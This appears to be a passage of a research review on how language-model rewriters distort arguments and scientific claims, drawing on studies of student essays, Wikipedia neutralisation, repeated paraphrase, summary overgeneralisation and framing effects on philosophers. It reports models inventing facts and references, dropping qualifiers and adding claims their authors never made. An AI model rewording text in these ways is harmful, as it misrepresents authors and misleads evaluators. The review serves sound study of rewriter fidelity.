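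One student's introduction listed four benefits of self-driving cars and four objections, including lost profits in other industries and situations that the technology can't handle, before siding with the benefits. Under the general instruction, GPT-5 mini kept the benefits but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. It also added that continued investment and deployment are the responsible course, which the student hadn't said.

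Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models push essays towards support for self-driving cars. They base this on examples and didn't count how many of the 86 essays changed sides. Not all the essays they print in full shift that way. One student argued that the cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and GPT-5 mini's rewrites of that essay stayed critical under all five instructions.

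The claims in that essay got weaker. The student wrote that current tests are "proving" that the cars create more danger than the convenience is worth. In the "minimal" version, early results only "suggest" that the convenience "may not outweigh the risks". The conclusion that the cars would do more harm than good became a statement that they "present serious trade-offs". In the grammar version, the cars are "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term". A reader might find these claims more reasonable, but the student didn't make them. In the study of AI writing assistance, models instead made writers seem more confident on average, so a rewriter's effect on confidence may depend on how bold the original was.

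In another essay, a student described a car accident involving her roommate's friends and then discussed self-driving cars. She said that such cars would help the environment because they "would be electric". The grammar version changes this to a claim that they could help *if* they are electric, and the "minimal" version changes it to a prediction that fleets of self-driving cars would probably speed up the adoption of electric power. Both changes make a weak premise easier to defend, so an evaluator would be grading a better argument than the student's. The "minimal" version also adds that the accident "has haunted me". The draft contains nothing like this, so the model invented a fact about the student and added an appeal to feeling.

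### What the measured shifts show

To measure how much the essays changed, Abdulhai and colleagues computed an embedding of each draft and plotted it as a point in two dimensions. The students' own revisions moved these points short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, in roughly the same direction, and into an area that no student's essay occupied.

The size of the shift depended heavily on the instruction. Without expert comments, the reported shift for GPT-5 mini was 0.051 for grammar correction, 0.240 for a rewrite at a similar length and 0.361 for expansion. A plain request to rewrite produced about two thirds of the shift that came from asking for new material.

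Grammar correction produced larger shifts when the model also had the expert's comments. On a second embedding model, the shift rose from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini. The experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that followed their advice would change the content because it was asked to. According to the paper's abstract, models significantly alter meaning even when they are given expert feedback and asked only for grammar edits. The small shifts without feedback suggest that much of this effect comes from the feedback.

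Embedding distance also depends on style, and the models changed the style of every essay in much the same way. Under the "minimal" instruction, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. These changes could shift all the essays' embeddings in one direction even if the rewrites kept every claim. The models also replaced a large share of the students' words. On a measure of difference in word frequencies, where 0 means no difference, the "minimal" versions averaged between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the students' revisions. Claude Haiku replaced more vocabulary under the "minimal" instruction (0.570) than under the general one (0.476), as one would expect, since the "minimal" prompt asks for a rewrite.

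The content can also change when the shift is small. The student who described the accident originally said only that she was wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one. In her revision, she argued that society shouldn't adopt them and added that they would destroy jobs and make people less attentive. Students can change their minds when they revise their own essays, but a rewriter can't change the author's position, so student revisions are a poor standard for judging a rewriter's fidelity.

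The findings therefore differ in what they establish:

| Finding | Changed wording? | Changed meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Different vocabulary | Yes | Can't tell |
| Fewer pronouns, more adjectives | Yes | Only where a first-person report was evidence |
| Large shifts in one direction on the map | Yes | Can't tell |
| More words associated with emotion | Yes | Can't tell |
| Reversed premise, missing objections and new claims in the printed essays | Yes | Yes |

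Testing two edits of the same student essay would calibrate the map and make it more informative. One edit would put the essay into the models' formal style by hand while keeping every claim, and the other would reverse its conclusion in the student's own words. If the first edit moved the essay further than the second, the distances would mostly be measuring style.

The increase in emotional words matters for persuasion even if it doesn't change the meaning. Under the general instruction, the models raised the density of positive words by 37% to 54%, of words associated with trust by 17% to 53%, and of negative words by 24% to 38%. The students' revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. The paper's introduction states that the models roughly doubled both positive and negative sentiment, which is more than these figures support.

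Some of the increase may come from the counting method. Abdulhai and colleagues used a list of words that people associate with emotions, so words like "danger" or "benefit" can be counted even in an unemotional sentence. Replacing pronouns with nouns and adjectives leaves more words that could be on the list, which would help explain why positive and negative words both became more common. Still, "has haunted me" is clearly more emotional than the draft, so a rewriter can't be relied on to tone a text down without being told to.

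Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those without access. This is evidence about co-writing rather than rewording, because the model often supplied the argument and there was no finished original to preserve. People with access also chose how much to use the model, and those with no firm opinion may have been more likely to rely on it heavily.

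### Rewriters with instructions to be neutral

Researchers had already tried more suitable instructions on older models. In *Objective Argument Summarization in Search* (2024), Ziegenbein, Syed and colleagues tested whether a rewriter could make rude or emotional online arguments suitable for a civil debate. They used two versions of Alpaca, an early open language model. Both were prompted to make the argument more appropriate with minimal changes, and one was also trained further, with a reward based on an automatic classifier's score for how appropriate its output was. Five people ranked the original and both rewrites for each of 100 arguments.

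| Version | Similarity to original (BERTScore) | Appropriate, according to classifier | Ranked most appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged argument | 1.00 | 0% | 2% |
| Alpaca with prompt only | 0.67 | 40% | 13% |
| Alpaca with further training | 0.18 | 97% | 85% |

The 97% figure overstates the training's success, because the classifier that measured it came from the same work as the one that supplied the reward. The human rankings are better evidence that the training worked, but the raters judged appropriateness, so they had no reason to mark down a rewrite that dropped a premise.

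It is harder to say how much content the trained version lost. Its score of 0.18 suggests a large loss, since Baral got about the same for unrelated sentences, but the two scales may not be comparable. Ziegenbein and colleagues inspected the rewrites and report, without giving a count, that the vocabulary changed but the main meaning and reasoning were mostly intact. They also deliberately preferred appropriateness to similarity, because the content of a personal attack is itself inappropriate and a rewriter has to remove it to make the argument civil.

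In the main illustration, two sentences from an online discussion say that parents shouldn't teach their children that sex is evil or dirty, and that "maybe" they should teach responsibility and learn to talk about it. The "objective" version says that teenagers need accurate information and that open communication is "essential" for them to understand the risks. The rewriter dropped the central claim, that sex isn't evil, strengthened "maybe" to "essential", and added the risks, which the original doesn't mention. The result is polite and sensible, and someone who disagreed with the original might well accept it.

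Wikipedia allows a stricter test because its volunteer editors have neutralised many sentences themselves. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to neutralise passages that editors had flagged for biased wording, then compared its versions with the editors' own. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but it also changed much that they had left alone. The editors removed more words than they added, and GPT-4 did the reverse.

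Given the invented sentence "The brilliant general won the battle," an editor would delete "brilliant". A rewriter that also changed "won the battle" to "secured a decisive victory through careful planning" would score perfectly on removing the biased word, but it would have added two claims about the battle. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that verifying such additions would be extra work for Wikipedia's moderators.

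Crowdworkers who didn't know which version came from GPT-4 rated it more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that changes in grammar and style influenced these ratings, although GPT-4 was told to make minimal edits. They also thought some of the extra changes were improvements, because GPT-4 sometimes applied the neutrality rules more thoroughly than the editors did. But the added fluency is a new wording cue that readers who see only the finished text may mistake for neutrality.

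Part of the difficulty is recognising biased wording. When Ashkinaze and colleagues showed models a mix of biased and neutralised passages, the best combination of model and prompt classified 64% correctly, against 50% for guessing. ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of passages biased when given no examples, while Mistral-Medium leaned towards calling passages neutral. The models seemed to rely on simple signs such as strongly subjective adjectives. A rewriter like ChatGPT 3.5 would tend to change sentences that were already neutral, and one like Mistral-Medium would leave biased sentences in place.

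Alpaca and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these rates don't apply to current systems. But the newer models in the essay comparison also changed more than necessary, adding claims when simply asked to rewrite.

### Rewriters with instructions to improve the argument

Huber and Niklaus (2025) used some of the same student essays. They asked several models to improve student essays and very short arguments, and compared the originals with the rewrites using *CLEAR*, a set of 57 automatic measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning (the "semantic" level) and effect on the reader (the "pragmatic" level). The results therefore show what rewriters do when their aim is close to the opposite of removing persuasive force.

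At the semantic level, the longer texts became structurally simpler. Huber and Niklaus measured this with Rhetorical Structure Theory, which represents a text as a tree of relations between its parts, such as evidence for a claim or a concession within a reply. The trees became shallower after rewriting, which Huber and Niklaus plausibly take to mean that the texts were easier to understand. But a tree also becomes shallower when a reason for a reason disappears, so depth alone doesn't show whether a text became clearer or lost part of its argument.

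On average, the essays became slightly more neutral in tone. Llama 3.1, the model that Huber and Niklaus examined most closely, made 335 texts noticeably more negative and 211 noticeably more positive, and left 203 about the same. This is compatible with the increase in emotional words that Abdulhai and colleagues found, because a text can gain both positive and negative words and still get a more neutral sentiment score.

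The pragmatic level consists of language models' ratings of persuasiveness and coherence. Both ratings rose for nearly every combination of model and collection of texts. Huber and Niklaus expected first drafts to improve most, since they had the most faults to correct, but for two of the models the largest gains came on the second drafts, which the students had already improved with expert help. The ratings may therefore respond to polish as well as to better reasoning. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the rewrites 79% of the time, but nobody measured whether the rewrites changed readers' opinions.

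Huber and Niklaus also counted sentences that serve as premises. In the students' first drafts, the average number fell by 4.88 after rewriting. Merged sentences could explain the whole drop, because Llama 3.1 merged sentences an average of 5.51 times per text and the count assigns only one role to each sentence. If a student writes "The cars would save fuel. They would also reduce accidents" and the model joins the two with "and", the number of premise sentences falls from two to one, but the text still contains both premises.

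The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that the texts don't change semantically. Its measures cover tone, structure and similar properties, but none tests whether a particular claim was preserved. The manual comparison of ten texts from each collection also found a clear change in content, because Llama 3.1 sometimes invented more references when an essay already cited some. These inventions strengthen the authority cue the evaluator sees while making it less trustworthy.

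Huber and Niklaus list as a weakness one behaviour that would be desirable in rewording. Llama 3.1 neither explained nor removed a student's dubious claim that confused navigation systems could send self-driving cars down flights of stairs. An evaluator needs to see that claim to judge the student's argument, so a faithful rewriter should keep it. Improving an argument conflicts with representing it faithfully, and a prompt for rewording should specify which the model is to do.

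### Rewording the same text again

A second pass might remove wording cues that the first leaves in place. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had language models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row, each time starting from the previous result. The models soon began to alternate between two similar versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two passes earlier. The researchers had expected the wording to keep changing.

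Researchers measured how closely texts return to their earlier wording when models paraphrase them repeatedly. They used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled from 0 to 1. From the third pass on, they compared each text with the one from two passes earlier, averaged the distances and subtracted that average from 1. A score of 1 means the wording repeats exactly every second pass. Six models paraphrasing English sentences scored between 0.60 and 0.86.

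Repeated paraphrasing probably cycles between wordings because each model tends to express a given idea in one of a few ways. An instruction to paraphrase rules out the current wording, so the model switches to another of its usual wordings, and on the next pass it can return to the first. Using several models in turn didn't break the cycle, which suggests that they share many of their usual wordings. Randomly changing the prompt didn't break it either. Wang and colleagues weakened it by selecting less predictable paraphrases, but these were less faithful to the original's meaning.

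One printed example of how rewording affects content is an argument that Australia is the best country in the world. In the original, the main reason is the national belief in a "fair go", or giving everyone a chance.

| Pass | Role of the "fair go" | Australia's status | Closing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "The main reason" | "is the best country" | "the best country" |
| 1 | "A key reason" | "stands out as the best country" | "truly is the best country" |
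| 2 | "One of the main reasons" | "is considered the best country" | "truly the best place" |
| 3 | "A key reason" | "is often regarded as the best country" | "undoubtedly one of the finest places" |
| 4 | "A significant reason" | "is often viewed as one of the best countries" | "truly one of the most exceptional places" |

The first pass weakened the main reason to one of several and changed the claim that foreign goods are "made right here" in Australia to say that they are available there. The second pass turned the author's own opinion into a report of what people think, and by the fourth pass the country was only among the best. Each change looks minor compared with the previous version, so a fidelity check should always compare the latest text with the original.

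The wording cues survived rewriting better than the content did. The first pass added "truly", and the third replaced it with "undoubtedly" while weakening the claim it was supposed to support. The original's "spectacular" landscapes became "stunning", then "breathtaking", and later passes kept alternating between the two. Neither word is more neutral than the other, so continuing to swap them would not remove the praise.

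Wang and colleagues found that similarity to the original fell mainly on the first pass and only slightly afterwards, and that later passes mostly replaced words with synonyms. They didn't measure persuasion, so their results don't show whether a second pass reduces it. But if the first pass makes most of the changes, it probably also has most of the effect that plain paraphrasing can have on persuasive force. The similarity scores came from embeddings, which are poor at detecting lost qualifiers, so they may understate the drift in later passes.

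A second pass with a specific task could do better. An experimenter could give the model the original, the reworded text and a list of remaining cues, such as "truly" and "stunning", and tell it to change nothing else. The experimenter could test this by measuring how much persuasive force remains and counting changed premises and qualifiers after each pass. Another option is to make several separate rewordings of the original. Each one goes through a rewriter only once, so errors don't accumulate, and the checker can choose the version that changes the content least.

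## What rewriters change in scientific and technical texts

Much of the content of a scientific text is in its qualifiers, such as who took part, what dose they took and how long the trial lasted. A rewriter aiming for plain prose can easily mistake these details for clutter. Most of the evidence on how language models handle them comes from summaries, which have to leave something out. Shortening causes some of the errors in summaries, but a full-length rewording would probably share others.

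### Conclusions that get broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 were of 100 full-length medical articles.

Two coders classed a text as *generalized* if its findings included at least one of the following:

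- a *generic*, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category without a quantity such as "some" or "75%", for example "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, since the past tense ties a result to the people studied
- a recommendation, for example that doctors should offer a certain therapy

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalized. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of these abstracts were generalized, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't try the second prompt on every model.

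| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

The paper's headline figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages come from subtracting the 20 generalized originals from each model's total, which was 46 for DeepSeek and 93 for LLaMA 3.3.

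Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries included 20 more generalized texts than the originals, and ChatGPT-4.5's included 21 more. The researchers count only the ChatGPT-4.5 difference as significant, and even that doesn't meet the stricter threshold they set to account for multiple tests.

Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. This is true of LLaMA and Claude in the table, but with the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. The researchers tested the newest of the ten models in March 2025, so the rates may not apply to 2026 models.

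Asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalized summary by 1.90 across the models, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant. Length could also explain the increase if the prompt made the models write more, because a single broad sentence is enough for a text to count as generalized. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, by Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues, introduces a score based on labels for every clause, which should be less sensitive to length.

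Telling a rewriter to be accurate is not enough. A prompt that specifies what to preserve, such as the tense, the population and the size of the effect, might work better, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test one. In their study, the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower when the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is, was 0 instead of 0.7.

For the full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other experts. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70), but the difference in how often such conclusions appeared was smaller. If 30% of the human summaries were generalized (an invented figure), their odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. The models' odds would then be 2.08, which means 68% of their summaries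 would be generalized, a little over twice as many. The comparison covered only GPT-4 models and DeepSeek, so it doesn't show how Claude compares with human experts.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake in a summary depends on its purpose. A patient wants to know whether a treatment works, and "it worked in the trial" doesn't quite answer that. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified and useful, but they didn't check whether the ones they counted were. The objection is weaker against applying their standard to rewording, because a rewording is supposed to represent the author's argument, and even a justified generalization is an addition if the author didn't make it.

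### Which errors come from shortening

The *Journal Watch* writers had to shorten the articles too, and their summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles themselves. Shortening therefore doesn't force a writer to broaden the conclusion. Examples from the abstracts show which changes save space:

| Original | Summary | Does shortening explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| At one of two weekly doses, dulaglutide was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | It is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them (LLaMA 3.3) | Mostly |
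| Drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a type of irregular heartbeat | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) | No |
| After diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" (ChatGPT-4o) | No |
| The results support using the Mediterranean diet for heart patients | Doctors should consider it as a preferred diet (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | No |

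LLaMA 3.3 saved space by leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. A rewriter with as many words as the original doesn't need to omit these details. But neither changing "did" to "does" nor adding a recommendation saves space, so both errors will probably also occur in full-length rewording.

The change from "was associated with" to "lowers" should carry over too. Peters and Chin-Yee list it as a change of tense, but it also turns a correlation into a cause. That is probably the more serious error, because people with one healthy habit often have others that could explain the correlation. The study's coding has no category for causation, so it may understate how much the models changed.

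Models can also drop hedges without shortening the text. Claude Haiku removed a student's "perhaps" when it was only supposed to correct the grammar. Researchers could directly test whether shortening is the main cause by having models reword the 100 medical abstracts at their original length and coding the results in the same way. If it is, the number of generalized texts should stay close to 20.

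### One finding in plain words

Plain language puts qualifiers at risk even when the length stays the same. Here is an invented finding about a sleeping pill:

> In adults with mild insomnia, 3 mg of the drug taken nightly for six weeks may have shortened the self-reported time to fall asleep by an average of nine minutes, compared with a placebo.

And a friendly version with the same number of words, 34:

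> If you have trouble sleeping, taking a small amount of this drug before bed each night can help you fall asleep noticeably faster than taking nothing.

The original has eleven qualifiers, counting the past tense as one:

| Qualifier | In the plain version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| adults | "you" | Lost |
| mild | – | Lost |
| 3 mg | "a small amount" | Altered |
| nightly | "each evening" | Kept |
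| for six weeks | – | Lost |
| may | "can" | Altered |
| past tense | present tense | Lost |
| self-reported | – | Lost |
| average | – | Lost |
| nine minutes | "noticeably" | Altered |
| compared with a placebo | "if you took nothing at all" | Altered |

The plain version keeps one qualifier, alters four and loses six. Some of the alterations are worse than they look. Changing "may" to "can" replaces doubt about whether the drug worked with a claim that it works at least sometimes. Replacing the placebo comparison with a comparison to taking nothing means the drug's effect is no longer separated from the effect of expecting a pill to work.

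Suppose the finding is a premise in an argument for giving the drug to teenagers with severe insomnia. The original wording makes it clear that the trial was on adults with mild insomnia, so readers can see the gap in the argument. The plain version leaves this out, and the conclusion seems to follow. If the author instead concluded only that a longer trial would be worthwhile, the plain version would make that conclusion seem overly cautious. A rewriter who drops qualifiers can therefore make a bad argument look better and a careful one look worse, which makes it harder for an evaluator to tell them apart.

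Plain words can keep all eleven qualifiers:

> In a test on adults with mild insomnia, some took 3 mg of the drug every night for six weeks. They said they fell asleep nine minutes sooner, on average, than those who took a dummy pill. The drug may have been the reason.

This takes 44 words, ten more than the original. A rewriter told to simplify a technical text without lengthening it might therefore drop qualifiers, so it would be safer to let the text grow.

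### The same sentence for different readers

Generics have an unusual advantage in an argument. One black swan makes "all swans are white" false, but "swans are white" allows exceptions. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) notes that people also need very little evidence to accept a generic as true. Yet in other research, students took generics to apply to almost every member of the category. A reader can therefore accept "the drug helps people sleep" on weak evidence and then apply it to nearly everyone.

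How widely a generic seems to apply also depends on the reader. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them in those two fields. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce ..."), in the past tense or with a hedge. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how widely the finding applied and how credible it was. For the generic versions, the ratings differed from those of laypeople as follows:

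| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Biomedical researchers' and DeepSeek's ratings of how widely the same sentence applied therefore differed by about one point. Changing a generic to the past tense lowered that rating by only 0.36 on average, so the choice of evaluator mattered more than the wording. A model judge could rate a reworded claim as sweeping when a biomedical researcher would rate it as modest.

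This doesn't prove that the sentence means different things to them. Someone who knows the research on statins may understand "statins reduce the risk" as a layperson does but doubt that it holds for everyone. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't distinguish a different interpretation from doubt about the claim. Repeating the experiment with made-up drugs would help, because nobody would already know about them.

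The change to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.49 points more than laypeople's. Relative to laypeople's, the two models' ratings rose by 0.20 and 0.28 points. If a rewriter turns "reduced" into "reduces", a psychologist is likely to notice that the claim has become broader, but a model checking fidelity may not.

Peters and colleagues also asked which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the human respondents, 64% chose "this study suggests that" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and one of its explanations was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek was closer to the human respondents, choosing "this study suggests that" 56% of the time. Both models were choosing between ready-made sentences, so the results don't show how often either broadens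 a text it rewrites. But they suggest that the preference for broad claims persists in models newer than those in the 2025 study.

### Omissions and errors

A summary can misrepresent an argument by leaving out its reasons, as well as by broadening its conclusion. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) measured such omissions in eight fairly small open models' summaries of legal opinions and computer graphics articles. Annotators had already marked the argumentative sentences in these texts, such as those giving the reasons for a court's decision. GPT-4o split the important arguments into single facts and judged whether each was present in the summary, missing or misrepresented.

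| Texts | Facts missing | Facts misrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| 100 legal opinions | 36% to 56% | 2% to 5% |
| 40 scientific articles | 34% to 50% | Under 1% |

Most of the omissions probably come from shortening, since the legal opinions in the collection average 4,382 words and the human summaries of them average 273. A full-length rewording has room for every fact. Human summaries of the scientific articles also had gaps, scoring 0.84 out of 1 for coverage, compared with 0.80 for the best of the eight models.

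In the legal summaries, the models covered the court's conclusions better than its reasons or the questions it had to decide. They also drew mostly on the beginning and end of an opinion. An evaluator who reads such a summary learns what the court decided but not enough about why, so the summary is a poor substitute for a rewording. When Elaraby and Litman told four of the models to focus on the key arguments, coverage improved slightly for two but not for the other two.

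The low rates of misrepresentation look encouraging for rewording, but they depend on how the judge classified lost qualifiers. Elaraby and Litman print two examples in which a comparison disappeared:

- An article on simulating fluids claims that its method has a property that an earlier method lacks. The summary mentions the property but not the earlier method. GPT-4o called this a misrepresentation.
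- An article on animation admits that its method costs slightly more to run than an older one. The summary calls the cost "minimal". GPT-4o called this an omission.

The second seems the worse mistake, because it turns an admitted disadvantage into a selling point. A follow-up, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), defines factual errors as contradictions or "unsupported renderings" of important content, and "minimal" fits that definition. Some of the missing facts may therefore be distortions. A full-length rewording could repeat them, so its error rate could exceed the 2% to 5% for legal summaries.

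### When a synonym breaks a deduction

Changing one noun can break a deduction. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, give the example of someone who says "My car has four wheels". It follows that this person owns a car. If a rewriter changes "car" to "vehicle" in the premise but not in the conclusion, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle might be a quad bike. A model that had accepted the original deduction correctly answered "unknown" to the new one. An evaluator who saw only the reworded version would blame the author for the gap.

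Changing the word in both places gives a valid argument with a different conclusion, that the person owns a vehicle. A broader word can also make a premise stronger. "All vehicles need number plates" is a stronger claim than "all cars need number plates" because it includes bicycles. A rewriter therefore can't avoid distortion by always choosing the broader term or always the narrower one. Many writers vary their nouns to avoid repetition, but in a technical argument the repeated word often connects the premises to the conclusion.

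Zhou and colleagues wanted to test whether models give the same answer to equivalent problems, so they needed rewordings that preserve the logic. Their method has three steps:

1. Write the premises and conclusion in first-order logic, a notation with symbols for "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if".
2. Change the formulas by a rule that is guaranteed to preserve the logic.
3. Have a language model translate the result back into English, with instructions to translate and not to reason.

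For example, "All birds can fly" becomes the formula on the left, where *B* stands for being a bird and *F* for being able to fly:

$$\forall x\,(B(x) \rightarrow F(x)) \;\equiv\; \forall x\,(\neg F(x) \rightarrow \neg B(x))$$

The formula on the right translates back as "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird." The wording is different, but "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety can fly" follows from either version.

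The remaining risk is that the rewording itself changes the meaning. Zhou and colleagues audited 360 pairs in which a model had answered the original and the reworded version differently. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 of the rewordings as suspicious, and human reviewers found that the meaning had changed in 4 of those. No one reviewed the other 306, so 4 is a minimum. If GPT-5.4 missed a change in 5% of them, there would be about 15 more.

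The audit also covers only the translation back into English, because the test problems came with formulas. For an ordinary argument, someone would first have to write the formulas, and qualifiers are most likely to be lost at that step. First-order logic has no symbol for "probably" or "may", so it could not express the finding about the sleeping pill without being extended. It also has no symbol for generic statements such as "birds fly". Writing that as "all birds fly" makes a reasonable claim false, because penguins don't fly. Arguments about what is possible or necessary need a richer logic, in which the order of the symbols can change the claim.

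Models can judge an argument differently after it is reworded, even if its logic is exactly the same. The six models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, changed their answers on 21% to 29% of the pairs of arguments with the same logic. Changes such as reordering or repeating the premises had the least effect, changing 16% of answers on average. Consistently replacing names or descriptions with arbitrary symbols, such as "social media application" with "property P", changed 33%. This is about as thorough as rewording can be, since it removes both the framing and the subject matter.

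The published figures show that the models did worse overall on the reworded problems, even if some of the changed answers were corrections. GPT-5.2 solved 73.3% of the original problems and solved both versions of 56.8%. For another 10.3%, it got the original wrong and gave a different answer to the reworded version. If all those different answers were correct, it solved 67.1% of the reworded problems, so the drop was at least 6 points. The same calculation gives a drop for each of the other five models, though the minimum for Llama 3.3 is only 0.6 points.

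Some of the rewordings were very awkward. One turned the premise that all social media applications have chat or video features into the claim that every application either isn't for social media or has at least one of those features. Another added "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion, which is logically harmless but distracting. A careful rewriter would avoid both and so should do less damage. But a rewriter who starts from the logical form still has to choose the equivalent version that is easiest to follow.

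## What rewriters change in philosophical arguments

Experiments on several hundred professional philosophers suggest that their expertise protects their judgments about imaginary cases from irrelevant influences much less than some of them have claimed. They may therefore need the safeguard of rewording too, even though they spend their careers separating an argument from the way its author puts it.

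### Philosophers as evaluators

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman began by varying the order in which people read moral cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of short cases, including one pair from the *trolley problem*. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar. The order influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as the comparison groups'.

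The participants also said whether they accepted the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When a second pair of cases reinforced the effect of the first, the figures were 70% and 28%.

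This second finding did not replicate in the two researchers' larger experiment, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), where 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. The order did still affect judgments of the cases themselves. Across philosophers and non-philosophers, 24% rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. A rewriter should therefore keep an author's examples in their original order, even though rearranging the parts of an argument is one of van Eemeren and Grootendorst's four operations.

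The 2015 experiment also varied the wording. The participants were 497 philosophers, 94% of them with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They read problems like Tversky and Kahneman's. In one, a disease threatens 800 people, and the options are to save 200 for certain or to gamble on a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. These are the results for the first problem each person read:

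| Group | Chose the gamble when the text gave deaths | Chose it when the text gave lives saved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Others | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to reflect and consider other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 77 seconds on the first problem, compared with 45 for the others, but the wording influenced them no less. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on framing. Only 13%, or about 65 people, claimed this expertise, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

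One reply is that the philosophers were responding to a real difference in meaning. David Mandel, whose argument Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss, suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version, and a rewriter could remove the difference by writing "exactly". Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because experts would know that the numbers are exact. Each person also read a second, similar problem with the opposite wording, and those answers were closer to an even split. If the words meant "at least", the second problem should have produced as wide a gap as the first.

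The gap was smaller on the second problem, where people who had just read the opposite description were less swayed. This gives some support to stating both numbers in a rewording, but no problem in the experiment gave both at once.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found a somewhat better result for philosophers. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing, and by the usual statistical standard only the disease-type problem swayed the philosophers. In another case, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople's agreement that he should do it depended on whether the sentence ended with the swimmers "being saved" or the fisherman "being killed", but philosophers' agreement didn't detectably depend on this. Horvath and Wiegmann concede that one might doubt this advantage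 after correcting for the number of tests, and the overall difference between the two groups wasn't significant. They also point out that nobody can predict which framings philosophers will resist without testing them. A developer who hires philosophers as graders therefore can't assume they will resist a particular framing.

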